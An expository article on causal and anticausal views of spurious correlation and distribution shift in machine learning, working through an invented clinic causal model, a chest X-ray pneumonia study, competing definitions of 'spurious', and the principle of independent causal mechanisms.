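# Causal and anticausal views of spurious correlation and distribution shift

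## Causal models and changes between training and use

A machine learning model predicts one quantity, the label, from others, the features, after training on examples that include both. Distribution shift is any difference between the population those examples came from and the population on which people later use the model. It does the most damage to models that rely on spurious correlations, which are roughly associations between a feature and the label that exist although neither influences the other. The causal view explains these failures by identifying which variables influence which, and which of these influences differ between the two populations. It also distinguishes causal prediction, which predicts an effect from its causes (estimating the risk of disease from smoking), from anticausal prediction, which predicts a cause from its effects (diagnosing a disease from an X-ray). The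 same change between populations can make one kind of prediction less accurate without affecting the other.

### Why learning theory needs a single distribution

The standard mathematical guarantees for learning do not cover such changes. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, lay out the assumptions. There is a joint probability distribution P over features X and labels Y. It can have any shape and the learner does not know it, but it stays fixed, and every training example is an independent draw from it. The aim is a function f with low risk, which means low expected loss on a new pair (X, Y) from the same P:

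risk(f) = E[loss(Y, f(X))]

Nobody can compute this without knowing P. Ordinary training therefore minimizes the average loss on the training examples, a procedure called empirical risk minimization. The substitution works because an average over many independent draws from P comes close to the expectation under P. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, give a typical guarantee for classifiers. With probability at least 1 − δ over m training examples, every function in the chosen class satisfies

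risk(f) ≤ training error + √( [h(log(2m/h) + 1) + log(4/δ)] / m )

Here h measures the flexibility of the class as the largest number of points that its functions can label in every possible way. For straight lines in the plane, h = 3, because they can do this for three points that are not on one line but never for four points. As m grows, the square root shrinks towards zero. But the risk on the left is the risk under P. If patients who arrive after deployment come from a different distribution Q, the bound does not apply to the risk for them, and more draws from P do not change this.

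A held-out test set usually doesn't reveal such failures either, because developers usually make the training and test sets by splitting one dataset. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) points out that the two sets therefore come from the same distribution by default. *Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019) gives the example of a vision system that fails to recognize a cow because it is standing on a beach, a failure that would not show up in a test set of cows on pasture.

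A medical model can perform much worse at hospitals it was not trained on. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on patients from Indiana University's network. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH ones (1.2%), and ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A second network, trained to identify the hospital from the image, was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from both places, helped by a metal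 token that technicians place in the corner of the picture.

An image's origin also affects newer models. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, took a given X-ray and compared which other X-rays each model represented as most similar to it. Agreement between the models depended more on the source dataset and the radiographic view than on the medical findings. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) still lists shortcuts tied to image acquisition and to particular patient cohorts as a reason that generalizing across institutions is hard.

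### A clinic as a structural causal model

A simplified clinic with invented numbers keeps the essentials of the pneumonia case. It has five variables:

- H, the hospital (A or B)
- C, whether the patient smokes cigarettes
- Y, whether the patient has a certain lung disease, which is the label
- R, whether the radiograph shows a shadow
- M, whether the image carries a particular scanner mark

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable as a function of its direct causes and an independent noise term. The direct causes are the variable's causal parents, written PA. In general form the equation for variable V_i is V_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i), and for the clinic the equations are:

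- H := f_H(U_H)
- C := f_C(U_C)
- Y := f_Y(C, H, U_Y)
- R := f_R(Y, U_R)
- M := f_M(H, U_M)

The sign := marks an assignment, which runs one way only. Curing the disease would remove the shadow, but retouching the film cures nobody. The noise terms U stand for everything the equations leave out. One can picture U_Y as a random number between 0 and 1, with the patient falling ill if it lands below a threshold that depends on smoking and hospital. The thresholds here are 0.50 for smokers and 0.25 for non-smokers at hospital A (suppose it serves a mining district), and 0.17 and 0.02 at hospital B. With 1,000 patients at each hospital, the expected counts are:

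| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 200 | 200 |
| Smokers with the disease | 100 | 34 |
| Non-smokers with the disease | 200 | 16 |
| All patients with the disease | 300 | 50 |
| Images with the scanner mark | 900 | 100 |

At both hospitals a shadow appears on the images of 80% of patients with the disease and 10% of patients without it.

Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child turns the equations into a causal graph: C → Y → R, with H → Y and H → M. The graph has no cycles, so no variable is its own indirect cause. The missing arrows matter at least as much as the ones drawn. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, treat the absence of a variable from an equation as an empirical claim, which can be false. The clinic's graph has no arrow from Y to M, which means assuming that staff never choose a scanner based on how ill the patient is. At the real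 Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues found that the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different makers, and that pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). A model of such a hospital would need either an extra variable for the department or an extra arrow.

With independent noise terms and no cycles, the joint distribution splits into one factor per variable, P(variable | parents), and the product runs over all the variables:

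P(V_1, …, V_n) = ∏ P(V_i | PA_i)

For the clinic this gives

P(H, C, Y, R, M) = P(H) · P(C) · P(Y | C, H) · P(R | Y) · P(M | H)

Five yes-or-no variables can have 32 combinations of values, so an unrestricted joint distribution has 31 free numbers. This one has 10. The rules of probability allow many other ways of splitting the same distribution, for example one that starts from P(M) and continues with P(H | M). What sets the causal factorization apart is that each factor corresponds to a mechanism, the process that produces one variable from its direct causes. If hospital B buys new scanners, P(M | H) changes and the other four factors can stay as they were. (That mechanisms do change separately like this is a substantive principle, and it needs its own defence.)

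### Chains, forks and colliders

The graph also determines which variables carry information about which others. Three small patterns are enough to work this out.

In the chain C → Y → R, smoking (C) causes disease (Y), which causes shadows on X-rays (R). Smokers have more shadows on their X-rays than non-smokers, but only because more of them are ill. Among patients with the disease, smokers and non-smokers show shadows equally often, so C and R are independent given Y.

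The graph M ← H → Y is a fork, in which the hospital H is a common cause, and so a confounder, of the mark M and the disease Y. Across both hospitals, 27.5% of patients with the mark have the disease, compared with 7.5% of those without it. Within hospital A, 30% of patients have the disease whether or not they have the mark, and within hospital B, 5% do. The mark helps predict the disease only because it indicates which hospital the patient is from. If the dataset does not record the hospital, H is a hidden confounder, and the comparison within hospitals is impossible.

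Zech and colleagues in effect varied the strength of one arm of such a fork. They assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each institution, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while varying the rate at each institution. When both rates were 5%, so that the hospital did not predict the disease, the network's AUC was 0.739 on the two training institutions and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the training institutions and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia images, so each Indiana AUC has a wide margin of error. Still, a network that used only the lungs should not have gained 0.16 on the training institutions from a change in how many sick patients came from each.

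C → Y ← H is a collider, where two arrows meet, and it behaves the opposite way. Smoking and hospital are independent in the clinic because 20% of patients smoke at each hospital. Among patients with the disease, however, 100 of the 300 at hospital A smoke (33%), compared with 34 of the 50 at hospital B (68%). Looking only at these patients creates an association between two variables that don't influence each other and have no common cause. This effect is usually called explaining away. The local dust is often enough to explain a case at hospital A, while a sick patient at hospital B has probably been smoking.

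Including only confirmed cases in a dataset conditions on a collider, even if nobody intends it. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) warn in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that the same thing happens when inclusion in a dataset depends on both the image and the label, as it can in a curated benchmark.

A feature that seems sensible to include can also be a collider. Subbaswamy and colleagues describe a tool for diagnosing lung cancer that uses chest pain and aspirin use as features. Smoking, which is missing from the data, raises the risk of cancer and leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, but doctors at some hospitals prescribe it more readily than at others. Aspirin use is thus a collider between smoking and local prescribing policy. Conditioning on it makes the policy informative about cancer, so the model's predictions go wrong where the policy differs from the one in the training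 data.

Larger graphs need a general rule, called d-separation. As Pearl and Bareinboim define it, a set of variables Z blocks a path between two variables if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider such that neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is in Z. If Z blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given Z in every distribution that fits the graph. In the clinic, the only path from the mark to smoking is M ← H → Y ← C. The collider at Y blocks it, so the mark carries no information about smoking. Conditioning on Y opens the path, and so does conditioning on the shadow R, which is downstream of Y. So among patients with a shadow, the mark carries some information about who smokes.

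### Interventions

An intervention, written do(x), replaces one equation of the model with a constant and leaves the others alone. Suppose someone stamps the mark on every image. The equation for M becomes M := 1, the arrow from H to M disappears, and the factor P(M | H) drops out of the product. The disease rate under this intervention is the average over the two hospitals in their ordinary proportions:

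P(Y=1 | do(M=1)) = Σ_h P(h) · P(Y=1 | h) = 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 17.5%

That is the overall rate in the pooled population, as it should be, since a stamp makes nobody ill. Someone who merely observes a mark weights the hospitals differently, because nine marked images in ten come from hospital A:

P(Y=1 | M=1) = Σ_h P(h | M=1) · P(Y=1 | h) = 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 27.5%

Confounding accounts for the entire ten-point difference between the two answers. There is no such difference for smoking, because C has no parents in this graph. The disease rate among people who happen not to smoke, 13.5%, is therefore also the rate that would result if nobody smoked.

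Schölkopf counts any change to an equation or its noise term as an intervention, not only replacing the equation with a constant. This broader definition links interventions to distribution shift, because a model of the old hospital can describe a new one if some of its equations are replaced.

### Domains and three kinds of shift

A domain is a setting with its own data distribution, such as a hospital, a state or a year. In the clinic each hospital h is a domain, with the distribution

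P_h(C, Y, R, M) = P(C) · P_h(Y | C) · P(R | Y) · P_h(M)

where the subscripts mark the two factors that differ between hospitals. Suppose a developer pools the images from A and B, does not record the hospital, and trains a model on the shadow and the mark. The best possible predictor for that pool gives a patient with a shadow a 75% chance of disease if the mark is present and 39% if it is absent. By the standard of learning theory it is making no mistake: under the training distribution these are the correct probabilities. Now a third hospital adopts the model. It has hospital B's low disease rate and hospital A's scanners. A patient there with a shadow and a mark has a 30% chance of disease, and the model still outputs 75%.

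The machine learning literature sorts changes between domains by which part of the joint distribution of X and Y moves.

- Covariate shift: P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same, as when more of a hospital's patients smoke, the risk for smokers and for non-smokers stays put, and smoking is the only feature.
- Label shift: P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same, as when the disease is rarer at hospital B than at hospital A but produces shadows equally often, and the shadow is the only feature.
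- Concept shift: P(Y|X) changes, as when the mark is the only feature and goes with a 27.5% disease rate in the pooled data but 5% at the third hospital.

These categories overlap. The shadow undergoes label shift between hospitals A and B, but a patient with a shadow has a 77% chance of having the disease at A and a 30% chance at B, so P(Y|X) also changes. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) use the term "concept shift" only when P(X) stays fixed, which excludes the shadow. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses the broader definition in the list above.

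Butler and colleagues consider it a more serious weakness that the categories ignore causal structure. P(Y|X) can change because a mechanism changed, because a hidden confounder has a new distribution, or because the data were selected differently, and the remedies are different. They illustrate this with a fictional sepsis model that loses accuracy at a second hospital. The investigators see that the inputs have a different distribution there and reweight the training data to match, which barely helps. The model needed calibrated measurements, because the two hospitals use different monitors that produce different readings for the same patient.

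## What makes a correlation spurious

The scanner mark is spurious by almost any definition. It neither causes the disease nor results from it, and a model that relies on it makes errors at the third hospital. Most features are less clear-cut, and researchers use the word "spurious" in several senses, so the same feature can be spurious in one sense but not in another.

The word "spurious" has had more than one meaning from early on. The statistician Karl Pearson applied it to an artefact of arithmetic, which Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* illustrates with bones. If someone groups independent measurements of three bones of the human skeleton in threes at random, then divides the first two in each group by the third, the two ratios have a correlation of about 0.5 (if all three bones vary equally in proportion to their size), because a small denominator makes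 both ratios large. Pearson also used the word for mixtures. A lecture slide by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, headed *Pearson's Shock*, quotes him as saying that a mixture of groups that individually show no correlation will show some, which "may properly be called spurious". The pooled patients of hospitals A and B are such a mixture.

### Accidents of the sample

Two unrelated quantities can correlate in a sample by chance. The textbook chapter *Association Is Not Causation* shows a very strong correlation between divorce rates and margarine consumption, and anyone who compares enough pairs of quantities will find similar ones. Among a million samples of 25 pairs of random numbers, the highest correlation is typically about 0.8. A held-out test set exposes this kind of coincidence because it does not recur in new samples from the same distribution, but the same test set would not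 expose the scanner mark.

Collecting more data does not remove a correlation between two quantities while both keep rising. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so bread tends to be expensive in years when the sea is high. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) explains that successive years are not independent draws from a stable distribution, so the frequencies in the record do not estimate any underlying probability.

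### Common causes and selection

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed the principle behind the causal definition in a book that appeared in 1956, after his death. Suppose two events A and B are positively correlated, meaning that P(A and B) > P(A) · P(B). Then either A causes B, or B causes A, or an earlier event C causes both and meets four conditions:

- P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) · P(B | C)
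- P(A and B | not C) = P(A | not C) · P(B | not C)
- P(A | C) > P(A | not C)
- P(B | C) > P(B | not C)

The first two conditions mean that A carries no information about B once C is known, and the last two mean that C makes both events more likely. Together, the four conditions entail the original correlation. Reichenbach's example is a travelling theatre company whose two leading actors tend to fall ill on the same night because they eat at the same restaurants. With the encyclopedia's numbers, the food is bad 10% of the time, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after bad food and 0.1 otherwise. Each is therefore ill on 17% of nights. Both are ill on 7.3% of nights, compared with the 2.9% expected if their illnesses were independent.

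Under the causal definition, a correlation is spurious if a common cause accounts for all of it. In the standard example, a drop in air pressure lowers the mercury in a barometer and also brings a storm. If the pressure drops while the barometer is broken, the storm is just as likely.

A common way to look for a common cause is to introduce a third variable and see whether the correlation disappears. Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, argued in 1954 that this is not enough, because a correlation also disappears when the third variable lies on the causal path between the other two. In the clinic, a fork runs from the hospital to the mark and the disease, and a chain runs from smoking through the disease to the shadow. The disease lies between smoking and the shadow and is not their common cause, yet it meets all four of Reichenbach's probability conditions for them. For example,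 38% of patients with the disease smoke, against 16% of the others, and shadows are also more common among patients with the disease. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* also warns that an event can satisfy the conditions without being a common cause. The two cases differ only in the direction of the arrows, which these correlations do not determine.

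Selection can produce a correlation that has none of Reichenbach's three explanations. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that learns to label green landscapes as cows because, in its training photographs, most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. The paper attributes this correlation to selection bias in the photographs. If this is right, the grass is a spurious feature even without a common cause, and Reichenbach's principle applies only to the population before selection. But farmers also put cows out to pasture, so the species partly influences the background, and to that extent the grass is an effect of the label.

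### Effects of the label

It is a mistake to treat "this correlation is not causal" as meaning "this feature is not a cause of the label". *Probing the Probes* (2025), a paper on detecting concepts inside neural networks, counts a feature as spurious if it predicts a concept but is "not causally necessary for it". Applied to a diagnosis, this definition would make the shadow on the X-ray spurious, since a patient can be ill without one. Taken literally, it would also make smoking spurious, because two thirds of the sick patients at hospital A do not smoke.

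A doctor should use the shadow, because ranking patients by the shadow alone gives an AUC of 0.85 at both hospitals (counting ties as half), while ranking them by smoking gives 0.60 at A and 0.75 at B.

In image recognition, most of the right features are effects of the label rather than causes of it. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, give the example of handwriting. Someone intends to write a 7, and the intention produces the strokes, so the image is an effect of the label. *Discovering Causal Signals in Images* (2016) makes a similar prediction for objects in photographs, because many of the features that an object's presence causes are parts of the object. A rule that excluded every feature that doesn't cause the label would therefore exclude a cow's shape as well as the grass around it.

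The background has no fixed causal role. A road and a car's shadow are both context rather than part of the car, but *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) points out that the road helps explain why the car is there, whereas the car causes the shadow.

In the dialogue that closes their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues add that whether the pixels cause the label depends on what the label records. The pixels cause the label if it is an annotator's judgement of the picture, but not if it is the result of a biopsy.

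### Correlations that change between domains

Arjovsky and colleagues define "spurious" without mentioning causes: a correlation is spurious if one does not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. If 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass and 90% in another, that variation is evidence that the correlation between cows and grass is spurious. The definition is still in use. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies their training method to text classification and notes that the method works only if spurious correlations vary across the training domains while the relationships relevant to the task stay the same. The method would therefore miss a shortcut that was equally strong in every training domain.

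Their first numerical example shows how far this is from the causal definition. It has three equations:

- X₁ := noise with variance σ²
- Y := X₁ + noise with variance σ²
- X₂ := Y + noise with variance 1

So X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect. Suppose that only σ² differs between domains. The best linear prediction of Y from X₁ alone has a coefficient of 1 everywhere. From X₂ alone, the coefficient is the covariance of Y and X₂ divided by the variance of X₂:

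2σ² / (2σ² + 1)

The coefficient from regressing Y on X₂ alone is 0.952 when σ² is 10, 0.976 when it is 20, and 0.167 when it is 0.1. Because the coefficient varies with σ², Arjovsky and colleagues class the correlation with X₂ as spurious, even though X₂ is a direct effect of Y and the equation that produces it never changes.

A patient with a shadow on the X-ray is much more likely to be ill at hospital A than at hospital B, so the shadow is spurious by the stability definition too. Doctors at the two hospitals should infer different probabilities of illness from the shadow, but it is equally useful at both for ranking patients.

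The effect of a true cause can also vary between domains. Suppose smoking raises the risk of disease by 25 percentage points at hospital A and by 15 at hospital B, with no confounding at either. A model that knows whether a patient smokes but not which hospital the patient attends will give the wrong risk for at least one hospital. Arjovsky and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the expected value of Y given all its direct causes is the same in every domain. In this example the hospital is one of those causes, so the assumption doesn't guarantee that a model that omits it will be accurate at both hospitals.

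Some features predict an outcome very reliably without causing it. A barometer left on the same wall predicts storms year after year. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight, which both follow the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the night, but a model could predict tides reasonably well from how bright the night gets. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025), which uses the causal definition, proves that spurious correlations can improve accuracy in linear regression as long as the distribution stays the same.

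Intervening on the feature breaks these relations. If someone carries the barometer up a mountain, the mercury falls without any storm. Schölkopf and colleagues make a similar point about storks, whose numbers correlate with the human birth rate. A statistician may be able to predict births well from stork numbers, but a government could not raise the birth rate by breeding storks. If it tried, the predictor would presumably go wrong in that country too.

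Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, draw the general conclusion that a non-causal relation probably fails in some possible domain but may hold in all the domains of a given study, and they find many stable non-causes in real data as well. Their simulation is less convincing as a test of causality. It generates the label as

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

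where x is a feature that they call causal, r is a group of features that they call non-causal, and a and b are fixed weights. With s = 1 in both training and test data, a regression on all the features beats one on x alone. With s = −1 in the test data, the order reverses. But if this is a structural equation, r is a cause of y. The simulation shows the damage that a change of sign does, and r would do the same damage whatever its causal role.

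Calling a correlation unstable also means little until someone specifies the domains. Every correlation fails under some conceivable distribution, so no feature could work under all of them. Bell and Wang complain that researchers who define spuriousness in terms of generalization rarely name the distributions they mean.

### Relevance and harm

Bell and Wang studied what machine learning researchers mean by "spurious" in practice. They searched for papers on spurious correlations, spurious features and shortcuts, and classified 287 of them by the researchers' reasons for objecting to a correlation. A paper could fall into several categories.

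| Reason for objecting | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It does not generalize to unseen data | 126 | 44% |
| It is not relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| It is socially or ethically harmful | 80 | 28% |
| A human would not use it | 53 | 18% |
| It is not causal | 12 | 4% |

The counts depend on how the two researchers read papers that often define the term loosely, but clearly only a minority of the papers use the causal definition. For the metal token in the chest X-rays of Zech and colleagues, the choice of definition hardly matters. The token has nothing to do with lungs, its position differs between hospitals, no radiologist would diagnose from it, and a wrong diagnosis can hurt someone.

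Elsewhere the reasons conflict. Most nurses are women, and Bell and Wang treat this as a fairly stable fact about the world. People can still reasonably object to an image generator that draws nearly every nurse as a woman. Minority groups really are frequent targets of online abuse, so mentions of them predict toxic comments, but a filter that uses this correlation will penalize harmless posts that mention them. In both cases the objection is to what the system does to people, and it would stand even if the correlation held everywhere. (One way to make such a demand precise is counterfactual invariance, under which changing only the sensitive attribute must leave the prediction unchanged.)

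Relevance is harder to define. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, first gives the statistical meaning of a spurious correlation, one due to coincidence or confounding, and then formally defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. But an attribute that correlates with the label in the training data does predict it there. To apply the definition, someone must first decide which predictions count, and that depends on the task. For instance, the flowers in a photograph are irrelevant if the task is to name the insect, but relevant if it is to describe the whole photograph.

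### Separate terms for separate problems

From here on, a *spurious feature* is one associated with the label only through a common cause or selection, so it neither causes the label nor results from it, even indirectly. An *unstable feature* is one whose relation to the label changes between the domains in question, whatever its causal role. "Relation" here means P(Y | feature), which is what a predictor estimates. Chance correlations are sampling error and fit neither definition. Whether a correlation is harmful is a separate question.

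The scanner mark is spurious and unstable. The barometer on the wall is spurious but stable. Smoking and the X-ray shadow are unstable between hospitals A and B, but neither is spurious. The grass behind the cow is unstable, and whether it is spurious depends on how much of the correlation comes from the photographers rather than the farmers.

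## The principle that causal mechanisms are independent

In the clinic example, we assume that disease produces shadows in the same way at both hospitals and that hospital B could get new scanners without changing the other mechanisms. Both assumptions are instances of the principle of independent causal mechanisms. As Schölkopf and von Kügelgen put it, the process that generates a system's variables consists of "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other".

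Researchers use the principle to support three different claims:

- Modularity: one mechanism can change without the others changing.
- No shared information: knowing one mechanism tells nothing about another.
- Sparse mechanism shift: when a distribution changes a little, usually only a few of its mechanisms have changed.

Schölkopf and von Kügelgen include modularity and the absence of shared information in the principle itself, and offer sparse mechanism shift as a hypothesis consistent with it. One of these claims can hold when another fails. If one engineer designs two machines, a mechanic can alter either machine alone, so they are modular, but they share information because the plans of one reveal a lot about the other. If a hospital replaces its scanners, moves to another district and adopts a new X-ray technique in the same year, the shift is not sparse, even if the hospital could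 have changed each mechanism separately.

Variables can be dependent even when the mechanisms that generate them are independent. Disease and shadows are strongly associated in the clinic, but knowing that the disease rate at hospital A is 30% does not help us infer that 80% of sick patients have a shadow.

Sparse mechanism shift applies only to the causal factorization. If we consider only the disease and the shadow, P(disease) falls from hospital A to hospital B, while P(shadow | disease) stays the same. In the reverse factorization, into P(shadow) and P(disease | shadow), both factors change. The share of images with a shadow falls from 31% to 13.5%. The probability of disease falls sharply among patients with a shadow, and from 8.7% to 1.2% among those without one.

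### Autonomy in economics

Economists made the modularity claim first, under the name "autonomy". In 1944, Trygve Haavelmo assumed that changing one equation of a structural model leaves the others unchanged. In his example, a driver on a flat, dry road can establish an accurate relation between pressure on the throttle and a car's top speed, but that relation stops holding as soon as a working part of the car changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics still hold for the altered car, so they are more autonomous.

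John Aldrich's 1989 history of the idea, which Schölkopf cites, credits the economist Ragnar Frisch and colleagues with the view that the most basic question about a relation is how autonomous it is. According to the economist Kevin Hoover, Herbert Simon turned autonomy into a test of causal direction, in which the true causal order is the one that stays invariant under the right sort of intervention. Pearl later built the idea into causal graphs, treating each variable's dependence on its parents as a mechanism that could change on its own.

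The discussion so far concerns change, but the claim about information also applies to a single dataset in which nothing has changed. Lemeire and Dirkx formulated a version of this claim before *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2008; journal version 2010) gave it a theoretical foundation.

### Altitude and temperature

The standard example uses the altitude and average annual temperature of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. P(altitude) differs between the two countries because their stations are at different heights. Schölkopf expects P(temperature | altitude) to be similar, because the same physics determines the temperature at a given height. Imaginary interventions make it clear that altitude affects temperature and not the reverse, since raising the ground under a town would cool it, but heating the town would not lower the ground.

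Some invented numbers show what happens to each factorization. Suppose that temperature T, in degrees Celsius, depends on altitude A, in kilometres, as

T := 15 − 6A + noise with variance 1

The best linear estimate of temperature from altitude then has a slope of −6 in both countries. The slope for estimating altitude from temperature is

−6v / (36v + 1)

where v is the variance of altitude. If altitudes have a standard deviation of 500 metres, each extra degree lowers the estimated altitude by 150 metres. If the standard deviation is 200 metres, each degree lowers it by 98. The variance of temperature, 36v + 1, also depends on v. A change in P(altitude) alone therefore changes both P(temperature) and P(altitude | temperature), and the two changes are linked.

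Even within one population, P(effect) usually contains information about P(cause | effect). Von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption*, illustrate this with an effect y that is an increasing function f of the cause x, with no noise. Where f is nearly flat, a wide range of causes produces almost the same effect, so values of the effect pile up there. Take y = x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1. The density of the effect is 1/(2√y). The function that recovers the cause is √y, and its slope is also 1/(2√y). Anyone who knows that the cause is evenly spread can therefore work out the whole inverse mechanism from the distribution of the effect. Nothing like this works forwards, since an even spread of causes is compatible with any f. (Semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled examples to the training data,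 can exploit this dependence when the features are effects of the label.)

There are exceptions. In the altitude example, if altitude and the noise are both normally distributed, five numbers describe the data in either direction and none is redundant. An asymmetry then appears only when countries are compared.

### Shared information as compression

Ordinary statistical measures of information apply to random variables, and a mechanism is not a random variable. Janzing and Schölkopf therefore use Kolmogorov complexity. *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity* (2017) defines this, for a string of binary digits, as the length of the shortest program that makes a universal Turing machine (an idealized general-purpose computer) produce the string and halt. The complexity K(P) of a distribution is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities to any requested precision.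 The algorithmic information that two objects share is the saving from describing them together:

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

The cause and the mechanism are algorithmically independent if there is no such saving:

K(P(cause, effect)) = K(P(cause)) + K(P(effect | cause))

Both equations hold up to a constant that depends on the choice of Turing machine. A long match between two objects does not guarantee that they share information. If two people write down the same 1,000 binary digits, they have probably communicated, unless the digits are those of π, which a short program can generate and both people could have chosen on their own.

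Janzing and Schölkopf justify the postulate by picturing P(cause) as a property of a source that emits values and P(effect | cause) as a property of a machine that processes them. If the designs of the source and the machine share something complicated, the values passing between them cannot explain it, so there must be a further causal link, such as an engineer who built both. If no causal graph satisfies the independence condition, they reject every graph and suspect a hidden common cause, selection or a feedback loop.

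The principle that causal mechanisms are independent is an extra assumption, beyond the usual rules for causal graphs. *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) explains that the algorithmic version of those rules does not determine the causal direction between two variables, because describing x and then y takes as many bits as describing y and then x.

In their worked example, the cause X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the effect Y is normally distributed around μ + λX with standard deviation σ. Describing P(X) takes almost no information, and describing P(Y|X) takes the three numbers μ, λ and σ. In the reverse direction, P(Y) is a mixture of two normal curves, which already requires all three numbers. P(X|Y) is an S-shaped curve:

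P(X = 1 | y) = ½ [1 + tanh(λ(y − μ)/σ²)]

Its centre is μ and its steepness depends on λ/σ², so separate descriptions of P(Y) and P(X|Y) give these two quantities twice. If someone shifted the S-curve slightly and left P(Y) alone, the joint distribution would no longer consist of two normal curves. A model in which Y causes X therefore needs a coincidence that the true model does not. (How far such asymmetries reveal causal direction in real data is a separate question.)

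No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a search program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. The search program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. Compressing a file gives an upper limit on its complexity, but there is no general way to establish that a shorter description doesn't exist. Practical methods use computable substitutes for K, and their results depend on which substitute they use.

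The principle is also hard to apply to simple distributions. A true probability might have endless digits with no pattern, so Janzing and Schölkopf suggest describing probabilities only to a certain accuracy. For yes-or-no variables, such a description contains very little information. The clinic's disease rate of 0.30 and shadow rates of 0.80 and 0.10 contain so little that it hardly makes sense to ask whether they share any.

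### Evidence from many domains

Ordinary statistical tests can check whether mechanisms vary independently if there is data from many domains. *Causal de Finetti* (Guo, Tóth and colleagues, 2022) starts from a theorem that Bruno de Finetti published in 1931. A sequence of observations is exchangeable if reordering it does not change its probability. De Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no outcomes behaves as if someone had drawn a number θ at random and then repeatedly tossed a coin that lands heads with probability θ.

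Guo and colleagues extend the theorem to pairs of a cause X and an effect Y. They add one condition, for every n:

(Y_1, …, Y_n) is independent of X_{n+1} given (X_1, …, X_n)

They then prove that the joint probability has the form

P(x_1, y_1, …, x_N, y_N) = ∫∫ ∏ p(y_n | x_n, ψ) · p(x_n | θ) dμ(θ) dν(ψ)

Here θ is the frequency of the cause in a domain, and ψ consists of the probabilities of the effect with and without the cause. θ and ψ are drawn separately, from μ and ν, so they are statistically independent. Knowing how common the cause is in a domain therefore doesn't help predict how the mechanism works there.

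The clinic example shows how the condition distinguishes cause from effect. Suppose we choose one of the two hospitals at random, and then two of its patients. If the first patient has the disease, the chance of a shadow on that patient's image is 80%, whether or not the second patient is ill. If the first patient has a shadow, the chance that this patient is ill is 63%, but it rises to 70% if the second patient also has a shadow and falls to 61% if not, because the second image is evidence about which hospital we chose. The condition therefore holds only when we treat the disease as the cause.

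In simulations with two observations per domain and up to 4,000 domains, Guo and colleagues' tests identified the right causal direction every time once there were enough domains. For graphs with four variables, they used 100,000 domains, far more than most real datasets contain. Their method also assumes no hidden confounders, and the proofs cover only categorical variables.

The theorem does not prove that real mechanisms vary independently. If hospitals that see more lung disease buy better scanners, θ and ψ are correlated and the condition fails. But data can reveal such a failure, which is an advantage over the version based on Kolmogorov complexity.

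### From independent mechanisms to stable predictions

The principle supports an argument for predicting from causes:

1. P(Y | PA), the distribution of the label given its causal parents, describes a mechanism.
2. Other mechanisms, including those that produce the parents, can change without changing this one.
3. Domains usually differ in only a few mechanisms, and this one is not among them.
4. So P(Y | PA) is the same in the new domain, and a model that has learned it remains accurate.

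The philosopher Nancy Cartwright denies that modularity is universal. In *Modularity*, Cartwright (2001) argues that in many systems, some effects have no cause of their own that can change them without affecting anything else in the system. In a toaster, moving a lever pushes out the rack and also breaks the electrical circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever, so nothing can move the rack separately while the toaster is intact, yet the lever clearly causes the rack to move. She also imagines a mechanism sealed in a vacuum so that nobody can reach one part without disturbing the rest, and it would be strange to conclude from this that nothing inside the mechanism causes anything.

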